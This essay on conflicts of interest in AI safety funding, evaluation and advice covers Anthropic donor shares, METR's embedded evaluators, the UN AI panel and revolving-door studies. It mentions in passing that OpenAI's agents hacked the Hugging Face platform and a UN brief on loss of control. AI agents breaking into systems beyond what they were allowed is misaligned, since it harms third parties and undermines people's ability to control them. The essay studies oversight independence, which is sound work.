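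These amounts depend on the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the cofounders' pledge at the latest private price. Less than a month later, it was worth $112 billion. Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, so the fund gains in two ways when the company does well.

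Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If the nonprofit keeps the shares and uses them for grants, its budget still depends on Anthropic's success.

Coefficient Giving may soon also manage wealth that other people made from AI. Smith calls it a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new donations. The other is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and includes "AI resilience" among its main areas. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it doesn't know how large it will become, because Anthropic's donors will decide individually.

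Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood, one of two outside organizations that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The argument is more convincing for future grants than for Redwood's current one, because most of the money Coefficient Giving has distributed came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, which began with Facebook.

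If Anthropic's shares fell by 10%, the fund and the employee program would lose about $14 billion. A serious accident with an AI model could therefore shrink safety budgets just when the work became more urgent. A researcher who publishes damaging findings about Anthropic could also reduce what her own donors have to give. Donors can limit these risks by selling their shares when the rules allow and holding other assets, but selling would not remove a founder's or employee's loyalty to the company.

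### Do grantees criticize the labs?

In late 2024, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI policy staff answered some of these concerns by noting that several grantees regularly criticize leading AI companies in official publications, and some propose rules that nearly all frontier labs appear to oppose. The funder has also supported hundreds of people who reject major premises of its work, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. The staff member thought the companies' precautions were inadequate and wanted the companies to face more criticism.

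This is a fair answer to the charge that the funder buys silence. It is a weaker answer to the concern about which work gets funded, because a donor can support plenty of critics and still neglect one kind. Some critics expect Anthropic's staff to give overwhelmingly to technical research and very little to campaigns for a halt to AI development. Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. AI money can evidently support regulation, but a company may still prefer the rules that cost it least.

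Lists of grantees that criticize AI companies can't show whether concentrated funding reduces such criticism, because whoever compiles them chooses the examples. A better test would start with every organization that applied for a first grant in a given period. Readers who did not know which applicants had succeeded would score how critical each organization's public statements about AI companies were in the two years before the decision and the two years after. If the successful applicants became milder and the rejected ones did not, self-censorship or pressure would be the likely cause. If the successful applicants were already milder than the rejected ones before the decision, that would suggest funders select milder organizations.

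Researchers could also compare how the same organizations respond to similar incidents at Anthropic and at Google, before and after the listing of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. If the responses favored Anthropic over Google more after the listing, that would suggest that the donors' shares influence them, unless Anthropic had simply handled its incidents better. They could also adapt Oostrom's method by having groups with different funders run the same safety test on the same model and comparing the groups' conclusions.

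Most of the statements are public, so scoring them would take little work. It would be harder to get the list of rejected applicants, which only the funders have.

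## When funders and researchers also advise governments and companies

Funders and research organizations also influence AI companies and governments directly by advising them. Officials often have little choice about whom to ask. Many people who understand advanced AI models work for the companies that sell them, and many others need grants, data or access from someone with a stake in the decision.

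### Two directions of influence

An adviser can steer a client toward problems that the adviser funds or studies. An institute that has spent years on one method of testing AI models will probably tell a ministry that such tests are important, much as Tyndall told the Board of Trade that lighthouses needed more research. The adviser may be sincere, because specialists tend to notice problems in their own area first. But a ministry that hears from only one kind of specialist may never learn about problems outside that specialty.

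A client can also influence its adviser. A company may control unreleased models, internal data or money that the adviser will need again next year, which gives the adviser a reason to describe a serious weakness as room for improvement. This pressure exists as long as the company is free to end the arrangement, even if it never threatens to.

An adviser's attachment to a subject mostly affects which risks it writes about, while its dependence on a company affects how harshly it judges that company. An organization with both problems could exaggerate the danger from AI in general and understate the faults of the one model it has special access to.

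An adviser who also does research can check claims independently. Suppose a company tells a ministry that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model. Any adviser can ask how the company measured this, but one with a research team can also spend a week attacking the safeguards, and may find a method that the company never tested. Contact with officials also helps advisers and funders choose useful research questions.

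### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response.

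Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to understand AI research better and get to know leading researchers, which would help it choose other grants. It justified the size of the grant partly by the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If that happened, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organizations that worked only on reducing risks.

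The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organizations of their kind largely because of its technical advisers' views. OpenAI employees may therefore have helped persuade the funder that OpenAI was worth funding. The funder also consulted other AI labs and safety organizations.

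The disclosure was unusually frank about personal conflicts, but it left out an organizational conflict that would have remained even if someone without those personal ties had taken the board seat. A board member owes loyalty to OpenAI, while a funder of AI safety may want to support OpenAI's critics and competitors. Open Philanthropy also planned to decide whether to renew the grant partly by asking whether its involvement was improving OpenAI. Karnofsky would know more about that than anyone else at the funder, but he would be judging his own work.

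Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. In that case, Open Philanthropy was trading some of its credibility for influence.

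Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but it is much harder to say whether the board seat changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a board member a little over two years after its founding, so the funder got the position it had paid for. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one board member's influence is difficult to establish. The comment is some evidence that he tried to influence OpenAI, but hardly any that he succeeded. A list of the decisions he tried to change, and what OpenAI did in each case, would be more informative.

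Some critics think the grant did harm by helping OpenAI speed up AI development. The usual reply is that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and Open Philanthropy pointed out in 2017 that the lab had significant other income. But if OpenAI could easily do without the money, the funder could not gain much influence by threatening to withdraw it, and Karnofsky would have had to rely on persuasion.

### The UK institute and the companies it tests

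The UK AI Security Institute advises policymakers on the risks of advanced AI, but it depends on the companies whose models it tests. It has no legal power to demand access to unreleased models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It recently expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research agreement, and AI companies help fund its Alignment Project.

Access is probably a stronger source of pressure than money. If the companies stopped contributing to the Alignment Project, the institute would award fewer grants to outside researchers but could still do its main job. If they stopped sharing unreleased models, it could not warn ministers about a dangerous model until the public had it.

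A lab that excluded the institute after a critical report would also be taking a risk. The exclusion would attract attention, particularly if competitors continued to cooperate, and Parliament might respond by making the tests compulsory. Companies could not refuse if the institute had a legal right to test, but they might then do only what the law required and stop volunteering the technical help that makes a test informative.

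The institute does not need anyone's permission to test open-weight models. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber capabilities as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Such work could help reveal bias. If the institute consistently described the same weakness more harshly in open models than in closed ones, one possible explanation would be that it depends on companies for access to closed models. A fair comparison would have to account for users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards.

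### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Some nonprofits now assess AI companies from inside the companies' offices. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the goal is to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

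*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. The first major report under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

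METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know they are not seeing the whole argument. But they can't check the hidden part and have to trust METR's judgment, so METR's independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

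On the same day, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is evidence that reviewers invited by a company can contradict it. A harder test would be a report that gave the company a strong reason to cancel a profitable release.

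An earlier assessment involved far less secrecy. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes. The October assessment covered a more commercially sensitive subject, which may explain the difference. If so, evaluators who get closer to a lab's research may learn more but be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

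In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A short delay can give a company time to fix a security flaw before attackers read about it. A delay that lasts until after a model's release is more serious, because the findings can no longer affect the decision to release it.

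The most skeptical account is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the arrangement began. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

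METR can deal with some of these ties by choosing carefully whom it sends to each company, but it can't do much about Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Breaking that pledge would embarrass the company, but it could probably hire a more lenient evaluator and still keep the pledge.

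### How the climate panel got its conflict policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN's member states, has advised governments for much longer than any AI safety organization. For its first two decades it had no conflict of interest policy, although its parent agencies did. This became a problem when critics attacked its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, for advising green energy companies and sitting on their boards. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2010), he replied that he had been cleared of any conflict and had given away all the money the companies paid him.

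Critics were also questioning the accuracy of the IPCC's reports and its impartiality on climate policy. In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that the panel had done a good job overall but needed a conflict of interest policy, among other reforms. Pachauri welcomed the review and stressed that the panel's main conclusions about the climate were not in doubt, according to the UN's *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010). Donating his fees may have removed his financial motive, but the panel had no agreed way to decide whether this was enough without a conflict of interest policy.

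The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approved a conflict-of-interest policy in November 2011 and has amended it three times. The 2024 version (IPCC, 2024) defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A pending job application counts as a current interest, but the possibility of applying for a job later does not.

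The policy also distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, meaning strongly held opinions. A person who could gain directly and materially from a report has a conflict, and may have to sell shares or withdraw from a discussion. The panel deals with bias, such as a belief that one solution is best, by choosing authors who hold different opinions. An AI adviser's attachment to a favorite research agenda would often be a bias. Recusal would be the wrong remedy in those cases, and a government would do better to seek advice from people with competing agendas.

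Authors, review editors, senior officials and professional support staff must complete a disclosure form before they start work, and report any changes each year. The leaders of each working group evaluate the authors' forms and can refer difficult cases to a central committee. If an author has a conflict that can't be resolved but can make a unique contribution, the committee may let them continue, as long as it publicly discloses the conflict and its reasons for the exception. This exception would be useful in AI safety, where the only expert on a question may also have a stake in the answer.

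Outsiders can't check whether the panel applies its policy consistently, because most disclosures remain confidential and the panel destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The central committee also consists mostly of the panel's own elected leaders. Under one rule, which addresses conflicting roles rather than private interests, people who prepare a report should avoid being in a position to approve their own text on behalf of a government. A safety institute could adopt the same rule for researchers who write a risk assessment and then advise the minister on whether to accept it.

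The main burden of disclosure is the time it takes, and the IPCC worries that too much paperwork would discourage people from taking part. If each author needs an hour to fill in the form and the evaluators need half an hour to review it, 500 authors would require 750 hours, or about 19 weeks of work for one person. An organization with 40 advisers would need only 60 hours.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

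The UN General Assembly appointed a similar panel for AI in February 2026. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity. Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted to protect the panel from the influence of large technology companies, yet four members work mainly for such companies in the US. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel's leaders to write them.

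The UN's *FAQ* states that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. But the panel's first report, in July, included no individual declarations, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without stating how much each had given or on what conditions. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the article's publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network.)

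| | Climate panel | UN AI panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the conflict rules | Member governments | The panel's leaders |
| Members' declarations | Mostly confidential | Required, but not in the July 2026 report |
| Control over conclusions | Governments approve the summary line by line | The UN does not review or approve findings |
| Time for a main report | Six to seven years | One year |

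Tucker and colleagues doubt that disclosure would be enough. They also recommend a standing conflict of interest committee, and a pooled fund so that no donor's money pays for a particular report. They are concerned that the July report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some prominent panel members. They do not question those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

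On September 21, the panel published a brief about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The brief concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Four days later, Ahmed's investigation for Byline Times, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

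Acknowledging conflicts of interest does not mean admitting that the work is biased. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. Any such process will find some conflicts among 40 AI experts. But unless the UN publishes the remedies as well, readers of the September brief cannot tell whether experts with a relevant interest recused themselves from it.

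Ties to donors could push a report in either direction, so the brief's severe conclusions do not show whether such ties influenced it. A donor with shares in OpenAI might prefer a mild report, but many donors to AI safety would welcome a strong warning, and an investor in another lab might not mind bad news about OpenAI.

The AI panel also includes company employees. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as reported in AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Under the climate panel's policy, this opinion would be a bias at most, and the AI panel could balance it with the opinions of more worried members. Her job, however, is an interest to disclose, and could be a reason for her not to work on a brief about a competitor's accident.

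### One adviser with several roles

The AI panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also advises the EU and Canada, and chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government. In April 2025, the British government announced that it would give Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Quebec, a £720,000 contract without competitive bidding. Kahl thinks the reason was practical, since the report needed staff who answered to its chair. The government assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires the government only to confirm that the assessment took place.

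Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, which awarded his nonprofit LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months. In another House of Lords question, in October 2026, a peer asked what interests the project's advisers had declared and who had recused themselves. The government confirmed that the advisers have no role in choosing grants, but did not address the declarations. It is also unclear whether the advisers helped design the first call for proposals, which came out on the day the government announced their names.

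Kahl is mainly concerned that each institution checks only its own decision. A procurement official examines the contract and a grant panel examines the application, but nobody examines how an expert's roles affect one another. Kahl wants each institution to consider the outside roles that bear on its own decisions, and does not want a global supervisor for this. The IPCC already uses a form to ask about positions with other organizations in climate science. The Alignment Project could ask its advisers the same question about AI and publish the answers, along with any decisions they withdrew from.

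## How recruiting and job moves carry knowledge and bias

Unlike Bengio, who holds several roles at once, most people in AI safety take on theirs one after another. Within a few years, a researcher may work for a funder, a nonprofit, a government institute and an AI company. Researchers bring skills and contacts to each new employer, and sometimes loyalties to previous ones.

### From a first course to a job

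Coefficient Giving points newcomers to BlueDot Impact's courses and 80,000 Hours' career advice. A common next step is a fellowship, followed by a grant or a job at a nonprofit, government institute, or frontier lab.

MATS has trained more than 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have cofounded an AI safety startup that is still active. According to MATS, its mentors come from many of the places where fellows later look for work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. In 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organizations.

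GovAI fellows from 2025 went on to the UK institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI also gave 15 researchers one-year visiting posts and lent some staff to the UK's science department and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

These placement figures don't show how much difference the programs make. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its data, and people that strong might well have found jobs without the program. Comparing the outcomes of the last applicants admitted with those of the first ones turned down would give a better estimate.

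One organization can be involved at nearly every step, as Coefficient Giving is.

| Step | Examples | Coefficient Giving's involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction to the field | BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours | Recommends both |
| Fellowship | MATS, GovAI | Gave MATS an early grant; funds GovAI |
| New organization | Project Tailwind | Looks for founders and funds them |
| Nonprofit job | Redwood, Epoch AI, Resolution | Funds all three |
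| Government institute or lab | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Former fellows of its grantees work at both, and a former employee joined Anthropic |

Someone who follows this path may need the same funder's approval several times. That gives the funder a long record of the person's work, but one bad impression can also do lasting damage.

### What people bring with them

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the program with improving their research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably overrepresents alumni who did well. Still, the answers suggest that fellows gain trust as well as skill. For example, an employer who knows a mentor can ask how a candidate reacts when an experiment fails.

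Job moves also spread unpublished knowledge. Researchers seldom write papers about methods they gave up on, but someone who moves from a lab to a government institute remembers them. A confidentiality agreement may prevent her from giving details, but she can still suggest that her new colleagues try something else first, which might save them months.

The organization she leaves loses some of that knowledge. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger names three long-serving AI strategy researchers who left in 2025. He was sorry to lose them but considered it a good sign that other organizations could now do such work. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, is on METR's technical staff. Coefficient Giving increasingly needs people who can turn outside research into grant plans.

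### Three ways recruiting can bias judgment

Recruiters may select people who agree with them. A mentor who believes in one approach to alignment will tend to find applicants who share that belief more promising, and those applicants are also easier to supervise. At MATS, mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them for summer 2026. Mentors also pass on their methods, and do so more directly than in Holman and Bruner's simulation, where a method spread because newcomers copied well-funded researchers. MATS has some protection against this bias because its roughly 100 mentors come from rival organizations. An employer with a single agenda has less protection, though its staff may work faster because they agree on the basics.

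People may also avoid criticizing an organization that could soon employ or fund them. A lot of money can be at stake, since some people Coefficient Giving tries to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company.

Joe Carlsmith, another of the three researchers who left Coefficient Giving, is a counterexample. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it. Anthropic was evidently willing to hire someone with these views, but a less established researcher still hoping for an offer may be more cautious.

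Finally, a funder has an interest in the success of people whose training it paid for. Coefficient Giving presents its first grant to MATS as one of its best early bets. If MATS alumni later applied for grants and did badly, that bet would look worse, so Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have a mild reason to favor them. Berger also has a personal conflict, since his letter discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

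A funder could test for this favoritism by having outsiders score all applications, then comparing alumni with other applicants who got the same scores. If the funder approved alumni more often, it was probably favoring them if their projects turned out worse than the others, and probably knew something useful that the outsiders did not if their projects turned out better.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

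The clearest evidence that a future job can affect present decisions comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. The law firm's name is on the cover sheet of the office's letters, so the examiner knows which potential employer she is dealing with.

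In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners who went on to work in patent practice had handled about 7% of the applications. Within each technical specialty, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann also allowed for some examiners being more lenient and some firms being more successful in general.

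Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The difference was 8.5–11.9 percentage points, and the average grant rate was 63%.

Four further comparisons make an innocent explanation less likely. In that explanation, an examiner approves a firm's applications because they are good, and later joins the firm for the same reason.

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
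| Other firms in the same ZIP code as the later employer | Grant rate about 5 points higher, with the fullest controls |
| Years of strong and weak hiring in the private sector | Extra leniency of 16 points in strong years, 7.4 in weak ones |
| Firms near the examiner's old university | More grants from examiners who later left; no such pattern among those who stayed |
| Later citations of the granted patents | 21–27% fewer for patents granted to the future employer |

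The lower citation counts are especially strong evidence, because better applications should have led to patents with more citations. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) raises another objection to studies of this type, which is that lenient behavior might attract job offers even if the official was not seeking any. The university comparison helps answer this objection, because examiners had chosen their universities long before they saw an application.

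An examiner may avoid annoying people she is about to ask for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not suggest that examiners and firms made secret deals. Examiners who later left also seem to have made better decisions in general, as the patents they granted received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' did. The patent office could therefore lose some of its best staff if such moves were banned.

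Junior patent examiners largely decide alone, and their supervisors approve most decisions almost automatically. AI evaluators, by contrast, usually work in teams and publish reports that outsiders can criticize, which should limit the bias. But there are only a few frontier labs, so an evaluator who offends one loses a larger share of her possible employers than an examiner who offends one of many law firms.

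### The schooling hypothesis

The prospect of a better job could also make officials work harder. According to the "schooling" hypothesis, they build expertise that private employers will pay for, and strict enforcement is a good way to demonstrate it.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the prospect of future jobs affects how trial lawyers enforce the law at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. It followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fit the idea that this prospect encourages tougher enforcement, though there was also some evidence of lawyers currying favor with prospective employers.

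Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online career histories of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators traded leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues concede that the test is crude, because total flows of workers can hide favoritism by one official toward one bank.

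Under their version of the hypothesis, officials may also prefer complicated rules because banks will later pay for people who understand them. Similarly, an AI evaluator who hopes to become a consultant has a reason to recommend an elaborate test when a simple one would be enough.

Evidence from the SEC, by contrast, suggests that the prospect of outside jobs made senior lawyers more lenient. From 2014, the law limited senior staff's dealings with the agency for a year after they left. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that lawyers paid enough for the rule to apply then increased their enforcement activity. This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of lawyers' careers, because the rule changed the value of an outside job without changing the lawyers.

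The direction of the effect probably depends on what the future employer wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also finds that studies reach different conclusions for different agencies. An AI lab has good reason to hire someone who can find serious flaws in its models, since it wants to fix them, but less reason to hire someone who embarrasses it in public. An evaluator hoping for a job there might therefore report flaws thoroughly to the lab but describe them more mildly in published work. Comparing confidential drafts with published reports would be one way to check this.

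### A map of ties among labs, charities and evaluators

In November 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, called for AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) responded with an interactive map of the people and money that connect AI companies, evaluators and charities. Many of the charities have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

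Page Hedley heads Guidelight, an organization in this network. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a research fellow at a Georgetown University center, and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Bak-Coleman argues that such careers are common in these organizations and that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators.

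The map is a useful guide to ties that would otherwise take days to find. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build it and warns that it is not exhaustive, so it matters that readers can follow each connection to its source. The map is also evidence of how these ties look to outsiders. METR's test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. Someone who sees how closely these organizations are connected might well trust their assessments less, even if every report is accurate.

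The map cannot show whether the ties have changed any findings. A line between an evaluator and OpenAI could represent a former employee who still admires the company or one who left in anger. The map also doesn't compare AI safety with other fields. Any small specialty with a few large funders would produce a dense map, even one whose findings people have good reason to trust.

Bak-Coleman compares AI companies' ties to their evaluators with those of oil, tobacco and drug companies, whose money reaches the people who evaluate them. The tobacco example involves a foundation that Philip Morris funded. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, though it accepts substantial free use of the companies' models. Its ties to the companies are mostly through people and other donors, so the comparison is too harsh on METR, but it may fit other evaluators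 better.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether evaluators' ties to a company affect their findings. Researchers would give the same test results to evaluators with and without ties to the company, and reveal the company's name to a random half of each group. If seeing the name made only the evaluators with ties more lenient, the ties would be affecting their judgment.

### Cooling-off periods and limits on shares

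A cooling-off period restricts what people may do for a while after they leave a job. For one year, the US federal rule bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf and from representing or advising foreign entities. But they can take a private job immediately and advise their new colleagues behind the scenes.

The rule applies only above a salary threshold ($172,400 in 2021), and some officials avoid it by earning slightly less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of the regulators in those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behavior among congressional staff after a 2007 law introduced a one-year restriction. An AI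 safety institute could prevent this by applying its rule to everyone who assesses companies, whatever they earn.

Longer restrictions seem to add little benefit. In a model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the federal rule to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of government workers by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These effects are small partly because officials can stay below the salary threshold, so a rule without that loophole might reduce leniency more but deter more applicants.

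A mandatory year away between jobs would do much more harm in a field with few experts. If five of the 30 to 60 grant investigators in Hazell's estimate changed jobs each year and each had to spend a year outside the field, grantmaking capacity would fall by 8–17%. Their knowledge would also go out of date while they waited. Good researchers might refuse to join an evaluator if it meant a year without work afterward, and few nonprofits could afford to pay them for that year.

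A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Evaluators could agree not to discuss jobs with a company while assessing it, and not to represent that company to their former employer for a year after leaving that employer. People who join from a lab could wait a year before judging its models, but still explain to colleagues how its systems work.

Limits on shareholdings deal with money people already have at stake, so they would not have helped at the patent office, where the temptation was a future salary. Carlsmith considered refusing Anthropic's shares but decided to accept them for the time being, partly to donate some of the money and partly for his and his family's security. He noted that a cash salary can also make an employee reluctant to cause trouble.

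Carlsmith also discusses whether labs should pay safety staff entirely in cash. If the cash matched the value of the shares, this would remove one conflict without making safety work less attractive. If safety staff got neither shares nor matching cash, some able researchers would probably work on making models more capable instead. In the comments on the post, an Anthropic employee thought friends and status biased them far more than shares did. Another commenter replied that people often don't notice what influences them.

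Once Anthropic's employees can freely sell their shares, an evaluator could require recruits from the company to sell theirs before they assess any lab. The recruits would give up possible future gains, but they would no longer have to choose between the job and shares they could not sell.

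## Three health research bodies and what became of them

Limits on jobs and shares apply to individuals, but three older health research bodies show how whole organizations fared after combining roles for decades. The Health Effects Institute has received money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates for over 40 years. The Council for Tobacco Research had a board of scientists to assess its grants, but tobacco companies still used the council to defend cigarettes. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation helped create a drug that changed many patients' lives, and earned billions of dollars from it when it was one of the most expensive medicines available.

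### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car makers both needed research on exhaust fumes, but neither had much reason to trust studies that the other had paid for. The EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives looked for a better arrangement in 1978 and 1979, according to a presentation by the Health Effects Institute. The institute opened in 1980, with core funding from both sides. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts 24 car and engine makers among the institute's funders. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the government's share at $25 million for 2015 to 2020.

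The institute pays outside scientists, evaluates their findings and passes the results to regulators and companies. It therefore both funds research and advises, though it advises only by reporting evidence and does not recommend regulations.

The funders have little say in which studies the institute supports. Its presentation describes a procedure with several steps:

1. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
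2. The board appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors for approval.
3. The Research Committee selects all studies by open competition.
4. The Review Committee, a separate group, examines the results of every study.
5. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, along with the Review Committee's commentary.

At HEI Energy, an affiliate that copies this structure to study oil and gas production, the research committee also writes the calls for proposals and advises scientists during their studies. People who do this for several years will naturally want the studies to succeed, as a Research Sponsor at the UK AI Security Institute might. The Review Committee has no such involvement in the studies it reviews. Because the institute publishes the commentary, readers can see any doubts the reviewers had.

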